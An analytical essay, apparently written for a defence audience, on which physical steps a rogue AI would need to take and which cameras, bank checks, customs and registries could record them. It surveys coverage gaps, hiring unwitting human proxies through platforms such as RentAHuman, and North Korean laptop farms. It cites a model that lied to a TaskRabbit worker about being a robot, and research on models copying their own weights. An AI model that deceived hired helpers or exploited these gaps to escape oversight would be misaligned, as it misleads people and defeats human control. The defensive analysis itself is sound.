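# Where an AI adversary must act in the physical world, and what surveillance built for people can detect there

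## Surveillance built for people, and an adversary without a body

Human-focused surveillance means the sensors, records, checks and guards that states and businesses use to notice people, their identities, their vehicles and their goods. Examples include cameras in stations, passport checks at banks, customs declarations on parcels and guards at laboratory doors. Police and tax investigators use it daily. Most of it dates from a time when anyone worth watching was a person or an organisation run by people.

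An AI adversary is an AI system that pursues aims against human interests without a human directing it towards them. A fraudster who has a chatbot write his letters doesn't fit this definition, because he is an ordinary criminal using AI as a tool, and he still has a face, an address and something to lose. Researchers disagree about how likely a dangerous AI adversary is, but some defence analysts already want to plan for one. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, written at the US nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) describe a powerful rogue AI as a possible new class of threat actor. They think current doctrine overlooks this threat because defence planning deals with human opponents, whether states or smaller groups.

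How much a surveillance system misses depends on its coverage, which is the set of actions it would observe or record if they took place. A motorway camera covers every car that passes beneath it, including those nobody will ever ask about, but not the footpath behind the hedge. Coverage is separate from recognition, which is whether anyone later understands the record as part of something dangerous.

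### Faces, vehicles and phones

Britain's police describe their number-plate network as possibly the largest vehicle surveillance system of its type in the world. A camera photographs each passing vehicle, and software reads the registration and immediately checks it against lists of vehicles that police want to find. A match alerts officers, who may stop the car. The system keeps the time, place and image whether or not there is a match. In *National ANPR Service* (2025), a data protection assessment last updated in March 2026, police count 12,076 camera sets and 1,878 mobile cameras, which together submit more than 100 million reads a day. National databases keep each read for a year, so at that rate they hold roughly 36 billion. With the right authorisation, an investigator who first hears of a suspect in June can find out where his car was in January.

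In live face recognition, cameras scan the faces in a crowd, and software compares them with a watchlist of wanted people and immediately deletes everyone else's biometric data. According to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), London deployments between September 2024 and September 2025 scanned more than three million faces and led to 962 arrests, roughly one for every 3,000 faces, with ten false alerts. A six-month trial at London railway stations did far worse. It scanned more than 500,000 faces over 18 deployments and produced one alert, which was false, according to *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, from the trade site Biometric Update. A trial in Western Australia produced 209 alerts from more than 900,000 faces. The yield depends heavily on who is on the list and whether they happen to walk past. Someone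 who isn't on the list leaves no trace in this system, though ordinary station video of them may be kept for a month.

Mobile phones also leave a trail, because a phone has to register with nearby masts before it can receive a call, and the operator's records show its approximate location.

Combined, these sensors can follow one person closely. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (Mulligan, 2026) describes how cameras in transport hubs and outside the homes and workplaces of suspected spies let a security service monitor their movements and model their habits. People drop paper cups in the street every day, and occasionally a cup holds a message that a spy has left for an agent. Mulligan, a RAND researcher and former CIA officer who gives his own views, doubts that any surveillance system, with or without AI, could tell the two acts apart. A security service cannot investigate every piece of litter,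 but it can investigate every piece that a known or suspected intelligence officer drops.

Watchers often learn very little from an act alone, and it merits a second look because of who did it. Cameras and phone records identify that person because people's faces stay much the same, and people return home, carry phones, and have to travel to get anything done somewhere else.

### Names and payments

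The US rule *Customer identification program requirements for banks*, published in the eCFR, requires a bank to obtain a customer's name, date of birth, address and identification number, such as a taxpayer or passport number, before opening an ordinary account. A company has no date of birth to give, but it must supply a place of business and, if the bank relies on documents, papers that prove it exists. The bank must also check the customer against government lists of known or suspected terrorists. These steps are meant to give the bank a "reasonable belief that it knows the true identity of each customer". The rule recognizes two kinds of customer, individuals and the legal entities they set up, and a piece of software is neither.

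Once the account is open, the bank monitors its transactions. It reports cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, and any activity it finds suspicious, to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) lists 21.5 million cash reports and 4.8 million suspicious activity reports for the year. About 335,000 institutions and other filers send reports of some kind. Investigators searched the resulting database more than 63.9 million times.

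Of the cases that the US tax service's criminal investigators opened that year, 88.6% had at least one such report attached to the main suspect, but only 11.7% of investigations began with a report. The reports therefore mostly added information about people already under suspicion for another reason. The share of investigations linked to reports also varies with the crime. FinCEN links 47.6% of the FBI's active investigations in its organised-crime drug programme to suspicious activity or cash reports, against 15.1% in international terrorism. One likely reason is that drug trafficking moves a lot of money, while a terrorist plot may move too little for a bank to notice.

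Authorities can also ask banks about named subjects. In the same year they sent 1,065 requests about 6,883 subjects through a scheme that reaches nearly 14,000 financial institutions, and received 64,259 positive responses. This is a powerful tool for finding a suspect's accounts, but authorities must identify the suspect first.

### Goods

Customs controls apply to objects. A sender declares what a parcel contains and what it is worth, and officers choose which parcels to examine. There are so many parcels that officers have little choice but to rely on the declarations for most of them. The European Commission (2026) counts almost 5.9 billion e-commerce items imported into the European Union in 2025, and cites the pressure on customs authorities as one reason for a temporary duty of €3 that will apply until July 2028. CDE Almería, a European documentation centre at a Spanish university,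 reports more than 16 million parcels a day. Low-value parcels make up 97% of all items entering the EU and 2% of their value.

These controls assume a trader who has an address and would rather not pay a fine. That assumption is only partly accurate even for human traders, some of whom undervalued goods or split up orders to stay under the old duty-free limit of €150. But goods controls differ from cameras and bank checks because they can examine the goods themselves. A crate's weight, and what an officer or scanner finds inside it, do not depend on whether a person or an AI placed the order.

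### Guards and doors

Some places have a perimeter, with a fence, a locked door, a badge reader or a guard who knows the regular staff by sight. Police keep the British number-plate database in such places, in secure data centres inside the United Kingdom. They vet the staff who use it and require a reason for every search. *National ANPR Service* requires managers to close a user's account within 48 hours of that person leaving the force.

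The wall and the door there keep out physical intruders. The vetting and the 48-hour rule apply to employees, who have a past that vetting officers can investigate and a career they would not want to lose. An outsider without a body might attack the database over the network, and then only the digital defences could stop it. If the target were a freezer or a machine behind the wall, something physical would have to reach it.

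### What software leaves behind

A running AI system leaves physical and digital traces. Its processors give off heat and draw electricity, which someone usually meters and bills for, and a large enough system is detectable in a building's power demand. The system also exchanges data with other machines and logs in to accounts, and the companies that host those accounts record when and from where it does so. A cloud company may therefore know a good deal about what a customer's program has been doing.

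Cloud providers, network operators and electricity suppliers hold these records, though, while police and customs hold the plate reads and the parcel declarations. The records point to an account, an internet address or a data centre, none of which is the adversary itself. Police who arrest a human suspect have stopped him, but engineers who shut down one machine may have stopped only one copy of the AI. Generous and colleagues cite research in which AI models showed the potential to copy their own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and to set themselves up on rented cloud machines. The work they cite does not show an AI system operating at large for long.

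Surveillance built for people relies on the fact that a person is in one place at a time, cannot change their face at will, has to travel, and has a recorded date of birth. Each of these traits allows an easy and fairly reliable check, and designers had no reason to plan for a target that lacked them. A program that works only online can act in several countries within a second without traveling. Even a dense camera network would record none of this activity, because none of it happens in front of a camera.

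An AI adversary also lacks a person's fear of arrest, since a prison sentence means nothing to it. Much surveillance works by deterrence, because people who expect to be caught often do not try. In Mulligan's account, a spy who is found out faces expulsion at best and the local agent who helped him faces prison or worse, so both choose their meeting places carefully. Generous and colleagues warn that a rogue AI would have different motives and "might be impossible to deter or threaten". This is conjecture, since nobody has encountered such a system, and an AI adversary might still have reason to avoid discovery because it could lead to its shutdown.

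A physical step might close the gap. If a plan needs a drum of some chemical, or a machine moved from one building to another, a person or a machine has to bring it to a certain place at a certain time. A number-plate camera records the van regardless of who instructed the driver. The seller may ask who is buying, and a parcel that crosses a border has a declaration on it. During the step, the adversary depends on things that leave the kinds of trace human-focused surveillance was built to record. A physical touchpoint is a step that needs a physical act at a place where this surveillance has coverage. A physical step may still fail to close the gap, because the van may look like any other or the road may have no camera.

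Mulligan considers the physical world from the human defenders' side. He argues that if people lost control of a capable AI, they could no longer trust phones or email to organise a response, but the old spy methods of meeting in person and leaving messages in hidden places would still work. He shares the premise that an AI system has much less reach away from the network.

### Where coverage thins out

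Surveillance coverage varies from place to place. Until recently, only two police forces in England and Wales had vans for live face recognition, according to *Facial recognition in policing* by the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator. The technology is now spreading rapidly to other forces, many of them new to using it in public. London's police send the equipment to areas with more crime and plan to install fixed cameras in the West End and Soho. Cameras are concentrated where there are crowds and traffic. A farm track may have none for miles, so a delivery that would leave a dozen records in central London might leave one or none on the track.

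Surveillance at a single border crossing can also be good in one direction and much weaker in the other. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Border Crossing Data Annual Release* (2026) covers people and vehicles entering the United States by land from Canada and Mexico, but has no comparable federal figures for those leaving, because the border agency that collects the data concentrates on arrivals.

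Coverage varies even more between countries. Close surveillance of trained opponents has until now required teams of people, vehicles and long hours of waiting, and Mulligan judges that only the most capable services could mount it regularly. Cheaper cameras and software that sorts the footage are lowering the cost, so this uneven coverage is also changing.

The usefulness of the old controls against an AI adversary depends on how much of a dangerous plan must pass through places covered by surveillance built for people, which is still an open question. A plan may pass a camera or a customs desk by chance or because that route was convenient, but the controls protect more reliably if every workable way of carrying out the plan passes one.

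## What counts as a physical touchpoint

A physical touchpoint is a physical act that the AI cannot replace with a digital one and that happens in a place covered by surveillance.

Whether an act is physical depends on what it operates on, regardless of how large its effects are. The monograph *Physical AI* (2026) draws a similar line between AI systems. Digital AI works directly on text, images, software and records, while physical AI must produce a physical outcome, so a program that recognises a forklift in a photograph is still digital. *The Internet of Physical AI Agents* (2026) lists trading bots among the agents that exist entirely in software and already move markets. Their trades are digital acts, even though a bad enough one might cost a factory its funding.

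Whether a digital act can replace a physical one depends partly on the law. In the early 2020s the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export control agency, tightened its limits on selling advanced AI chips to China. By the middle of the decade, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the best chips could apparently rent time on them in data centres in neighbouring countries, using them remotely instead of shipping them into China.

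The law can also require a physical step when nothing in the task itself does. Andon Labs, which lets AI agents run small businesses as experiments, opened a shop in San Francisco managed by an AI agent called Luna. Luna claimed to have signed the lease, but the law required a human notary, as PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* reports. If the law accepted a purely electronic procedure, the same lease would no longer need a physical act.

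Surveillance can also miss a physical act entirely. In *Anticipating Biological Risk*, Batalis (2024), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divides the path to a biological accident or attack into planning and physical execution. Biosecurity specialists call the step from one to the other the digital-to-physical transition, because a design on a screen becomes an object. This step can happen in a private home, where Batalis describes working laboratories, many of them for hobby science or education. A hobbyist who grows harmless bacteria in a spare bedroom is doing something software could not do for her, with no camera or inspector there to observe it. Her purchases may have left records, but growing the bacteria leaves none.

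An online bank transfer, by contrast, changes entries in two databases and moves no physical object, so it isn't a physical touchpoint, however closely the bank monitors it. A list of every physical step in a plan would therefore overstate what cameras and customs officers could record, and it would leave out many monitored steps because they happen entirely on the network.

### Four kinds of physical act

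The simplest physical act is moving matter, such as taking a crate from a warehouse to a port. Customs declarations, export licences, carriers' tracking records and number-plate cameras all apply to the object being moved or the vehicle carrying it. Most of them produce a record at a particular place and time, and they record nothing further once the object has arrived.

Changing matter covers growing, mixing, cutting and assembling. It usually happens indoors, out of sight of public cameras, so controls focus on who may hold certain materials and where they may work with them. In the United States, the Federal Select Agent Program requires everyone who possesses, uses or transfers certain dangerous pathogens and toxins to register. Of the main US oversight policies for biological research that Batalis surveyed at the end of 2024, it was the only one that also covered research without federal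 funding. A laboratory that has no federal funding and uses only unlisted materials could therefore do a great deal of this work without coming under any of these policies.

A plan may also require occupying a place, whether for an afternoon in a meeting room or for years in a factory. Landlords, planning authorities and building inspectors oversee the right to be there, while guards, door badges and cameras monitor who is actually present. Occupation lasts longer than a delivery, so neighbours and electricity suppliers have more time to notice something unusual, though they may also get used to it.

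Appearing as a legal person means opening a bank account, directing a company, employing staff or signing a contract that a court would enforce. The controls are identity checks and public registers. This counts as a physical touchpoint, even though most of the paperwork is now online, because an AI has no legal personhood (Krook, 2026, *The AI Criminal Mastermind*), so a person or an organisation set up by people has to appear in its place. Luna chose two full-time workers for the San Francisco shop, but their formal employer is Andon Labs, according to Fortune (2026).

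This is the weakest of the four kinds. It counts as physical only while the check depends on a living person who holds a genuine document. If a seller accepts any name typed into a box, the step is digital.

One transaction can involve several kinds of act. Installing a machine in a rented workshop means moving the machine, occupying the workshop and finding a legal person to sign the lease. A carrier, a landlord and perhaps a bank therefore each hold a separate record of it, though nobody necessarily combines those records.

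### Request, execution and executor

To get the shop painted, Luna had to send somebody a message. The message was the digital request, the painting was the physical execution, and the painter was the executor. At one point Luna tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan while having trouble with the country menu on a contractor website. A request can be sent anywhere, but the painter had to be at the shop in San Francisco.

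Discussions of what an AI "can do in the physical world" often fail to distinguish between a request, the act of carrying it out, and the person who does so. An AI's ability to send a request doesn't mean that anyone will carry it out, and a person who does may not know where the request came from. Surveillance built for people mostly covers the act and the person who performs it. Requests leave traces with email companies, hiring platforms and payment firms.

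Criminal law has long dealt with the same separation. In *Saunders & Archer*, an old English case that Krook discusses, a man gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate some and gave the rest to their child, who died. The court convicted the husband of murder. It did not convict the wife, although she had handed the child the apple, because she didn't know about the poison. Lawyers call someone in her position an innocent agent, and the law holds the person who used her responsible.

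Krook argues that existing law leaves a gap in responsibility when an AI directs a crime, and he wants to reform the law to close it. He imagines a user who asks an AI agent to make money lawfully, and an agent that sets up an illegal pyramid scheme with hired human help. Under his analysis, the user and the developer lack the necessary intent, the AI cannot be liable, and the helpers are liable only if they knew what they were part of. Investigators using surveillance may quickly find the person who carried out the task and still have no person behind the request to look for.

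Customer checks run into this difficulty too. Batalis divides these checks into three questions: whether the customer exists and is who they claim to be, whether they have suitable credentials, and whether they have a valid need for the product. An employee or agent placing an order can answer the first two truthfully. But the need depends on what the requester intends, and the employee may honestly repeat a false explanation. Batalis warns that all three questions are costly and hard to settle even in ordinary commerce, partly because suppliers cannot recognise every small company and foreign institute that might have a legitimate reason to buy.

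### Applying the definition to hard cases

**An online order from an ordinary supplier** first involves a physical act when a warehouse worker takes the goods off a shelf. The supplier has a customer's name, a payment card and a delivery address. The carrier knows where the parcel went, and a road camera may have photographed the van. The people and vehicles involved would do the same for any other customer, so their movements don't stand out.

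Very little in such an order points to an AI. According to AI Directory's *Andon Labs opens San Francisco store managed by AI agent Luna*, Luna had a company credit card, an email address and a phone. A supplier would have had the correct details of a small shop in San Francisco. Luna also interviewed job applicants by phone without telling them it was an AI. Some may have guessed, but hearing a caller's voice doesn't settle whether the caller is an AI.

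An order counts as a touchpoint because its delivery is one. It leaves more to detect if the supplier asks who the customer is and why they want the goods, which suppliers don't do for ordinary items such as a box of printer paper.

**Rented cloud computing** is not a physical touchpoint, at least for the customer. Somebody had to build the data centre and bring in the chips, but renting them causes no new delivery. BIS used to reason in much the same way. Its earlier guidance, quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), held that a provider of computing capacity "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

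Remote access to computing power can still be heavily monitored. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre that will give companies based in China and certain other countries access to more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is the computing power of about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch figure in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that chip suppliers must ask foreign data centres whether their customers belong to the restricted group, and that a refusal to answer is a warning sign.

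The data centre operator therefore learns who rents the chips and where that company and its owners are based, but not whether a human being was in charge of the work. An earlier US proposal, from 2024, covered a broader set of foreign cloud customers. It would have required providers to collect names, addresses, payment details, email addresses, phone numbers and internet addresses, according to Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* lists the proposal as not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. Even those records would identify only an account holder. Automated activity on the account would prove little, because people normally rent cloud machines to run software automatically.

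Suppose an AI adversary took control of a self-driving van through its network connection and sent it across a city. The journey is a physical act, and it becomes a touchpoint if the van passes a number-plate camera. Police can trace the recorded plate to an owner, who may not know the van is gone, but there is no driver to question.

The owner's computer logs might show a strange login, but a human intruder could leave the same trace. In an essay on his site Schneier on Security, the security technologist Bruce Schneier describes connected devices as parts of a robot that exists only in aggregate, with its sensors and moving parts in many places and its processing somewhere else. On that view, the van is one part of the robot and the only part the road camera can record. Machines already in place can therefore replace the person who would act at a touchpoint, but the touchpoint remains.

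**A company registered online.** Anyone can fill in the form from a desk, and until recently the UK register, Companies House, did little to check that directors were real. Identity verification is now compulsory when setting up a company, according to the government notice *Notice served on bogus directors as Companies House changes come into force*. People who verify themselves online need their current address and photo identification, such as a biometric passport or a UK driving licence. An authorised accountant or similar firm can do the check instead. Registration is therefore a physical touchpoint to the extent that the check needs a real person with a real document.

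The person on record is the director or whoever controls the company. ABC Money's *About 90% of live companies complete Companies House identity checks* (2026) reports that by November 2026, a year after the checks became a requirement, Companies House had verified 12.18 million appointments. That was 85.55% of those due, leaving about two million unverified. Biometric Update's *UK Companies House reaches 90% digital ID compliance after first year* notes that these are company roles, not individuals, so one person with five directorships counts five times. Companies House also says better detection has stopped more than 2,700 suspicious incorporations. It doesn't say how many others got through, and presumably it cannot know.

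None of this shows whose idea it was to set up the company. The person who files the papers need not be the director, and identity checks on people who file for companies will start no earlier than November 2027, according to Mondaq's *Company Law*. A genuine director might be acting on an AI's instructions, and the company's entry in the register would look the same as any other.

Delivering a parcel to a willing recipient is clearly a physical touchpoint. The carrier holds the recipient's details, and so do customs officers if the parcel crosses a border. But a check for false identities will find nothing wrong, because the recipient gives a real name, lives at the address on the label and shows identification if the carrier asks for it.

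The recipient may know that an AI arranged the delivery, or may only know that somebody is paying. A hiring platform sometimes has better evidence of whether an AI is involved. RentAHuman is a marketplace where AI agents can pay people to run errands. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined 303 tasks there and found that 99 had come through channels built for software. This suggests that a program posted them, though perhaps with a human user behind it. The postman has only the parcel and a signature, so he can't make that inference.

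### Touchpoints, chokepoints and bottlenecks

People easily confuse touchpoints with chokepoints, which are steps that depend on very few suppliers, and with bottlenecks, which are steps that are slow or difficult. This is partly because physical work is often hard. The essay *When Bits Hit Atoms* claims that for any problem that touches reality, "that touchpoint will always become the bottleneck".

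Some physical touchpoints are quick, easy and not chokepoints. Krook reproduces a RentAHuman advertisement in which an AI agent asked for someone to bring its human user a Pepsi at the door of a private club in Barcelona within half an hour, including the time to buy it. This errand is a touchpoint if a camera covers the club's entrance, but it is neither slow nor difficult. It is also not a chokepoint, because many shops in Barcelona sell Pepsi and many people could deliver it. Ordinary laboratory supplies are a more serious example. Batalis describes large scientific suppliers, sharing between laboratories, and resellers of used equipment. A purchase from any of them may leave a record, but a strict check at one supplier will not cover the others.

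A step can also be a chokepoint without being a touchpoint. Customers can use a closed AI model only through its developer's service, so the developer controls all access and can monitor what users do. Asking the model a question requires no physical act. If a plan depended on one particular model, its developer could refuse service without any physical surveillance.

Repeated failure in the laboratory is often a bottleneck but not a touchpoint. Researchers may spend months repeating experiments and changing their methods, even when every material is easy to buy. In a private room, this work may go entirely unrecorded. The delay gives other people more time to discover the work, but only if something outside the room prompts them to look.

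Advanced AI chips come close to combining all three. Only a handful of companies can make them, a new factory takes years to build, and the finished chips have to travel to a data centre. Governments make use of the small number of manufacturers. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that under the November 2026 rule, chip makers and packaging companies need a licence to transfer certain advanced chips if the chip's designer lacks approved or authorised status. But a customer who rents the chips later doesn't have to go through the factory or the port, because somebody else has already brought them to the data centre. Tight control over who makes a product therefore doesn't guarantee an unavoidable touchpoint, one that lies on every workable route to the goal.

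## People who act on an AI's behalf

An AI adversary that needs a crate collected can use a machine, if a suitable one is available, or find a person to do it. A human proxy is a person who carries out a physical step for an AI, whether hired, deceived, coerced or willing. In 2023 ARC Evals, a group that tested AI models for dangerous abilities, published the log of a model that tried to hire a worker on the errand site TaskRabbit to help with a test meant to keep software out. The worker asked whether the customer was a robot, and the model replied that it was a person with poor eyesight.

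The worker could do that job from a sofa. A crate is different, because someone has to turn up.

### What a helper brings into view

When RentAHuman opened in February 2026, one of the first jobs offered was collecting a registered package from a post office, according to The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans*. An agent that posts such a job leaves records with the platform and with whoever handles the payment. The person who does the job leaves many more. Cameras and her phone may record her trip to the post office, where a clerk sees her face and probably asks for a signature. The payment she receives may leave another record, and her phone may still hold the instructions if police stop her on the way home.

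A person hired by an AI can also refuse, make mistakes or tell others about the job. Reece Rogers, a reporter for WIRED, offered himself for hire on RentAHuman at $5 an hour, and no agent contacted him. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* describes what happened when he applied for jobs himself. An agent called Adi offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to the AI company Anthropic on behalf of a start-up. When Rogers hesitated, Adi sent him ten messages within 24 hours, then an email. He later tried another job, and a magazine published his account of the experience, which is publicity that an employer with something to hide would want to avoid.

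It is unclear how much of this the software did on its own. Becher (2026) reports in *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* that Rogers found founders closely directing some of the supposedly autonomous agents in order to promote their companies.

An AI may persuade a nervous helper to go ahead. Mulligan lists the classic reasons for agreeing to spy as money, ideology, compromise (roughly, blackmail) and ego, and notes that AI models already rival humans at persuasion in some narrow settings. But to persuade someone, the AI has to tell them something, and a helper who later has second thoughts can repeat it to the police.

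### What the helper doesn't know

A helper can object only to what she knows about. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), a commentary by an Iranian lawyer, describes a hypothetical case in which someone asks an AI agent to learn another person's daily routine. The agent divides the job into small observations and gives each one to a different stranger, so no worker follows anybody and each reports a single ordinary fact. The lawyer sees much the same gap in criminal responsibility as Krook does, and with an AI adversary there would not even be a user to question.

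Each of these errands might take place in full view of a camera. The footage would show a man looking at a parked car, which would not seem suspicious until someone connected it with the other errands.

Dividing up a job has drawbacks, though. Ten workers mean ten people who may talk, ten payments and ten chances that somebody goes to the wrong address. Some work is also hard to divide. A technician who spends three weeks assembling equipment in a rented workshop will form some idea, possibly a wrong one, of what it is for.

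Workers may not even know whether their employer is a person, and on this there is some evidence.

### A study of 303 errands

On 20 February 2026, less than three weeks after RentAHuman opened, Mehta and Deshkumar downloaded all 303 publicly visible job advertisements from the site, which calls them bounties. Each record gave the task, the pay, the number of workers wanted and the channel the poster had used to reach the site.

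Of the 303 bounties, 99 (32.7%) came through channels built for software, which the study calls programmatic. Posters sent 47 of these through a standard that lets AI models use external services, and 52 with keys that programmers use to link their own code to the site. The other 204 came through the ordinary web page. The site's server assigns the channel label, so posters can't choose it themselves.

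Programmatic activity isn't necessarily autonomous, because a person may have started the program. Mehta and Deshkumar call their 32.7% a lower bound because software can also operate a web browser and would then look like a human visitor. This is correct for automation, but the study sets no lower bound for AI systems acting without human direction. The researchers concede that they can't rule out a human operator behind even the most suggestive accounts.

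Software probably did much of the posting. Among the programmatic bounties, 41.8% of consecutive posts came less than a minute apart, compared with 16.7% on the web page. The busiest account posted 20 jobs, typically 28 seconds apart, under three different names, one of which was "Claude". Another poster told workers to send their results to an address that exists only on the poster's own computer. A program might copy in such an address without anyone noticing, but a person writing to strangers would be unlikely to give it.

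A worker would not have learned any of this from the site. It labelled 300 of the 303 posters "human", including every one that had used a programmatic channel. It labelled two of the remaining three "other" and one "founder".

The median pay was $25 per worker, once the researchers had removed two joke offers of about a million dollars each. Their summary attaches this figure to the abusive jobs, but it is the median for the whole collection. Pay for the abusive jobs varied a good deal. To find them, the two researchers read every bounty separately and then compared their judgements. They agreed well beyond chance (a kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement) and settled 24 disagreements by discussion. They sorted the abuse into six classes:

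| Class of abuse | Bounties | Median pay | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account fraud | 8 | $13 | Opening email accounts in bulk |
| Standing in for someone else | 4 | $60 an hour | Attending job interviews under another person's profile |
| Reconnaissance and verification | 12 | $10 | Phoning a public library to confirm its opening hours |
| Social media manipulation | 5 | $1 | Following an account, with places for 500 workers |
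| Help with login codes | 1 | $60 | A request for someone with telecoms and cyber skills |
| Referral fraud | 5 | $4 | Joining a cryptocurrency exchange through a referral link |

The classes are broad. Calling a library counts as reconnaissance, and so does a job that asked a worker to find a named individual in San Francisco and approach them in person, though most people would worry only about the second. An automated system had assigned the library calls to human callers and was collecting the answers.

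Workers could do 91.7% of the jobs remotely, and the study counts only 14 that required someone to be in a particular place. (It also gives their share as 8.3%, which would be about 25 jobs, so one of the two numbers is wrong.) In one, an account offered $10 for photographs of a glacier with the location data intact. Another was the Pepsi delivery in Barcelona. RentAHuman is known for errands like these, but in its first weeks most posters wanted accounts, clicks, calls and other remote work.

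### How many of the jobs anyone did

The 303 bounties offered 12,049 places, because a single advertisement can ask for hundreds of workers. According to the study, 295 of the 303 bounties, or 97.4%, had filled at least one place. This can't be right, since 168 were still open and posters had cancelled another 50. The 295 appears to be the number of places filled, which would be about 2.4% of the total. Elsewhere the study gives a fill rate of 0.8%, and an even lower rate for the programmatic channels, so nearly all the places were empty on either figure.

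The median bounty drew 29 applications, so this wasn't for lack of interest. Of the 37 bounties marked as completed, 35 showed no places filled. Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that some posters collect the work during the application stage and never pay for it. One of the two tested this by following an Instagram page for a bounty and sending a screenshot as proof, and nobody accepted the application or paid. A single trial is weak evidence that the practice is widespread, and a new marketplace full of half-serious offers would produce similar numbers. Still, the data show that posting a job does not ensure that it gets done.

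### Seven simple rules

Mehta and Deshkumar also tested whether basic screening would have caught the abuse. They wrote seven rules to detect requests to open accounts, shared passwords, contact outside the platform, help with login codes, demands for secrecy or impersonation, large numbers of low-paid openings, and mass following on social media. The rules flagged 52 bounties, or 17.2%, and the researchers judged only one of those harmless.

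That result is encouraging but probably too good. The researchers wrote the rules after labelling the same 303 bounties and never tested them on new ones. They labelled two borderline bounties "security-relevant" only after a rule flagged them and they looked again. The numbers also don't quite match, since the six classes add up to 35 bounties but the rules supposedly caught 51 abusive ones. The posters made no effort to hide, and one openly asked for up to 100 new accounts. The researchers acknowledge that if a platform started screening, posters would soon choose their words more carefully.

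Still, the site appeared to have no screening at the time of the study. Most posters in February 2026 were careless, and simple rules would have stopped them.

### The marketplace by the end of 2026

RentAHuman had 539,000 registered workers within two weeks of opening. In July, JURIST reported more than 776,000 sign-ups. Clubic's *Les IA peuvent déjà louer des humains*, a French report from September, found over 800,000 profiles, and in December RentAHuman advertised "787k+" in more than 100 countries. Growth seems to have stalled after the first rush. As Clubic observes, the site's counter doesn't show how many people have earned anything. In March there were about 590,000 workers and 11,300 active bounties, according to Becher, and one of the founders put the number of finished jobs at 5,500. Even if a different person did each job, fewer than one registered worker in a hundred had completed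 one.

The rules have become more conventional since the launch, when payment came in stablecoins, cryptocurrency tied to an ordinary currency. By September the documentation described an 18% fee, money held in escrow until the customer approves the work, and withdrawals through the payment company Stripe. The terms make the customer responsible for whatever its agent does and require it to pay the people the agent hires. This helps when there is a real customer, but if an AI adversary had opened the account in a false name, a court could not find anyone bound by the terms.

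Ordinary payment systems restore some of the old checks. A writer for JURIST tried to sign up as a worker from Iran, and the platform told him that bounties weren't available in his country. He objects that this is a crude filter that shuts out honest people, and he may well be right. The refusal also shows that a marketplace for AI employers still depends on banks and card companies, which use country lists and named accounts.

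Checks on workers can also fail because the person who passes the check may not be the person who arrives. In *Account renting exposes the limits of current gig worker screening*, Ananthanpillai cites a survey by the credit agency TransUnion in which nearly a third of younger gig workers said they had rented out or shared their accounts. His company sells a remedy, so the figure calls for some caution. But a customer who checks that a RentAHuman profile is verified may still not know whether the person at the door is the one who was verified.

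### North Korea's laptop farms

There is no public case of an AI adversary directing human helpers. The closest precedents involve people who gave orders from abroad and needed someone else to act locally.

For years, North Korea has used stolen or invented identities to place IT workers in remote jobs at American companies. The workers can write code from anywhere, but a new employer usually mails them a laptop, which has to go to an American address. Someone there has to switch it on and install software that lets the worker control it from overseas. A house full of these machines is called a laptop farm. CrowdStrike, a security company that helped the FBI against the operation, says the farms solve physical, financial and legal problems that the North Koreans "cannot easily overcome from abroad" (Help Net Security, *FBI raids 40+ laptop farms helping North Korea pocket US tech salaries*,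 2026). An AI adversary that took remote jobs for money would also need someone to receive the laptop and set it up.

Christina Chapman ran a laptop farm at her home in Arizona for about three years, until the FBI searched it in October 2023. The Record's *Arizona woman sentenced to 8.5 years for running North Korean laptop farm* reports that she helped North Koreans get jobs at 309 companies. She labeled each laptop with the company and the identity in use, which helped the FBI. The scheme brought in more than $17 million, according to the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025). Chapman charged $176,850 for her part, or roughly $570 per employer, as Fortune (2025) reports.

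Other laptop farms lasted as long or longer. The US Department of Justice describes a multi-year scheme run by Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang that used at least 80 stolen identities at more than 100 companies. Kejia Wang received nine years in prison. In October 2026, prosecutors announced the arrest of two more Americans over a scheme that allegedly ran from 2019 to about July 2025 and reached about 70 companies. The same month, they disclosed that FBI agents had searched more than 40 homes in Texas and seized about 187 laptops and switching devices. The department didn't answer when asked whether the arrests and the searches were connected (Greig, 2026, *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms*).

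These farms left physical traces at every stage. A carrier delivered each laptop and recorded the delivery, the machines drew power around the clock, and their users appeared on payrolls. Yet the schemes lasted for years because each of these events looked ordinary at a time when millions of people were receiving work laptops at home. CBN News' *DOJ Breaks Up North Korean Scheme that Stole Nearly $1 Billion* quotes Ryan Raybould, the US attorney for northern Texas, as saying that anyone with 50 laptops in the family room is doing something wrong. He is surely right, but a family room is one of the few places where nobody is watching. CrowdStrike's part in the case suggests that digital evidence helped lead agents to the houses, where they found overwhelming physical evidence.

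After Chapman's sentencing, an American official said that even North Korea "can't succeed without the assistance of willing U.S. citizens" (WYSU, 2025). The record supports this claim, although prosecutors have an interest in making it. North Korea has a nuclear programme and a large staff of skilled hackers, yet it spent years paying Americans to plug in laptops, and presumably would have stopped if it had found a way to do without their help.

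### Saboteurs hired over the internet

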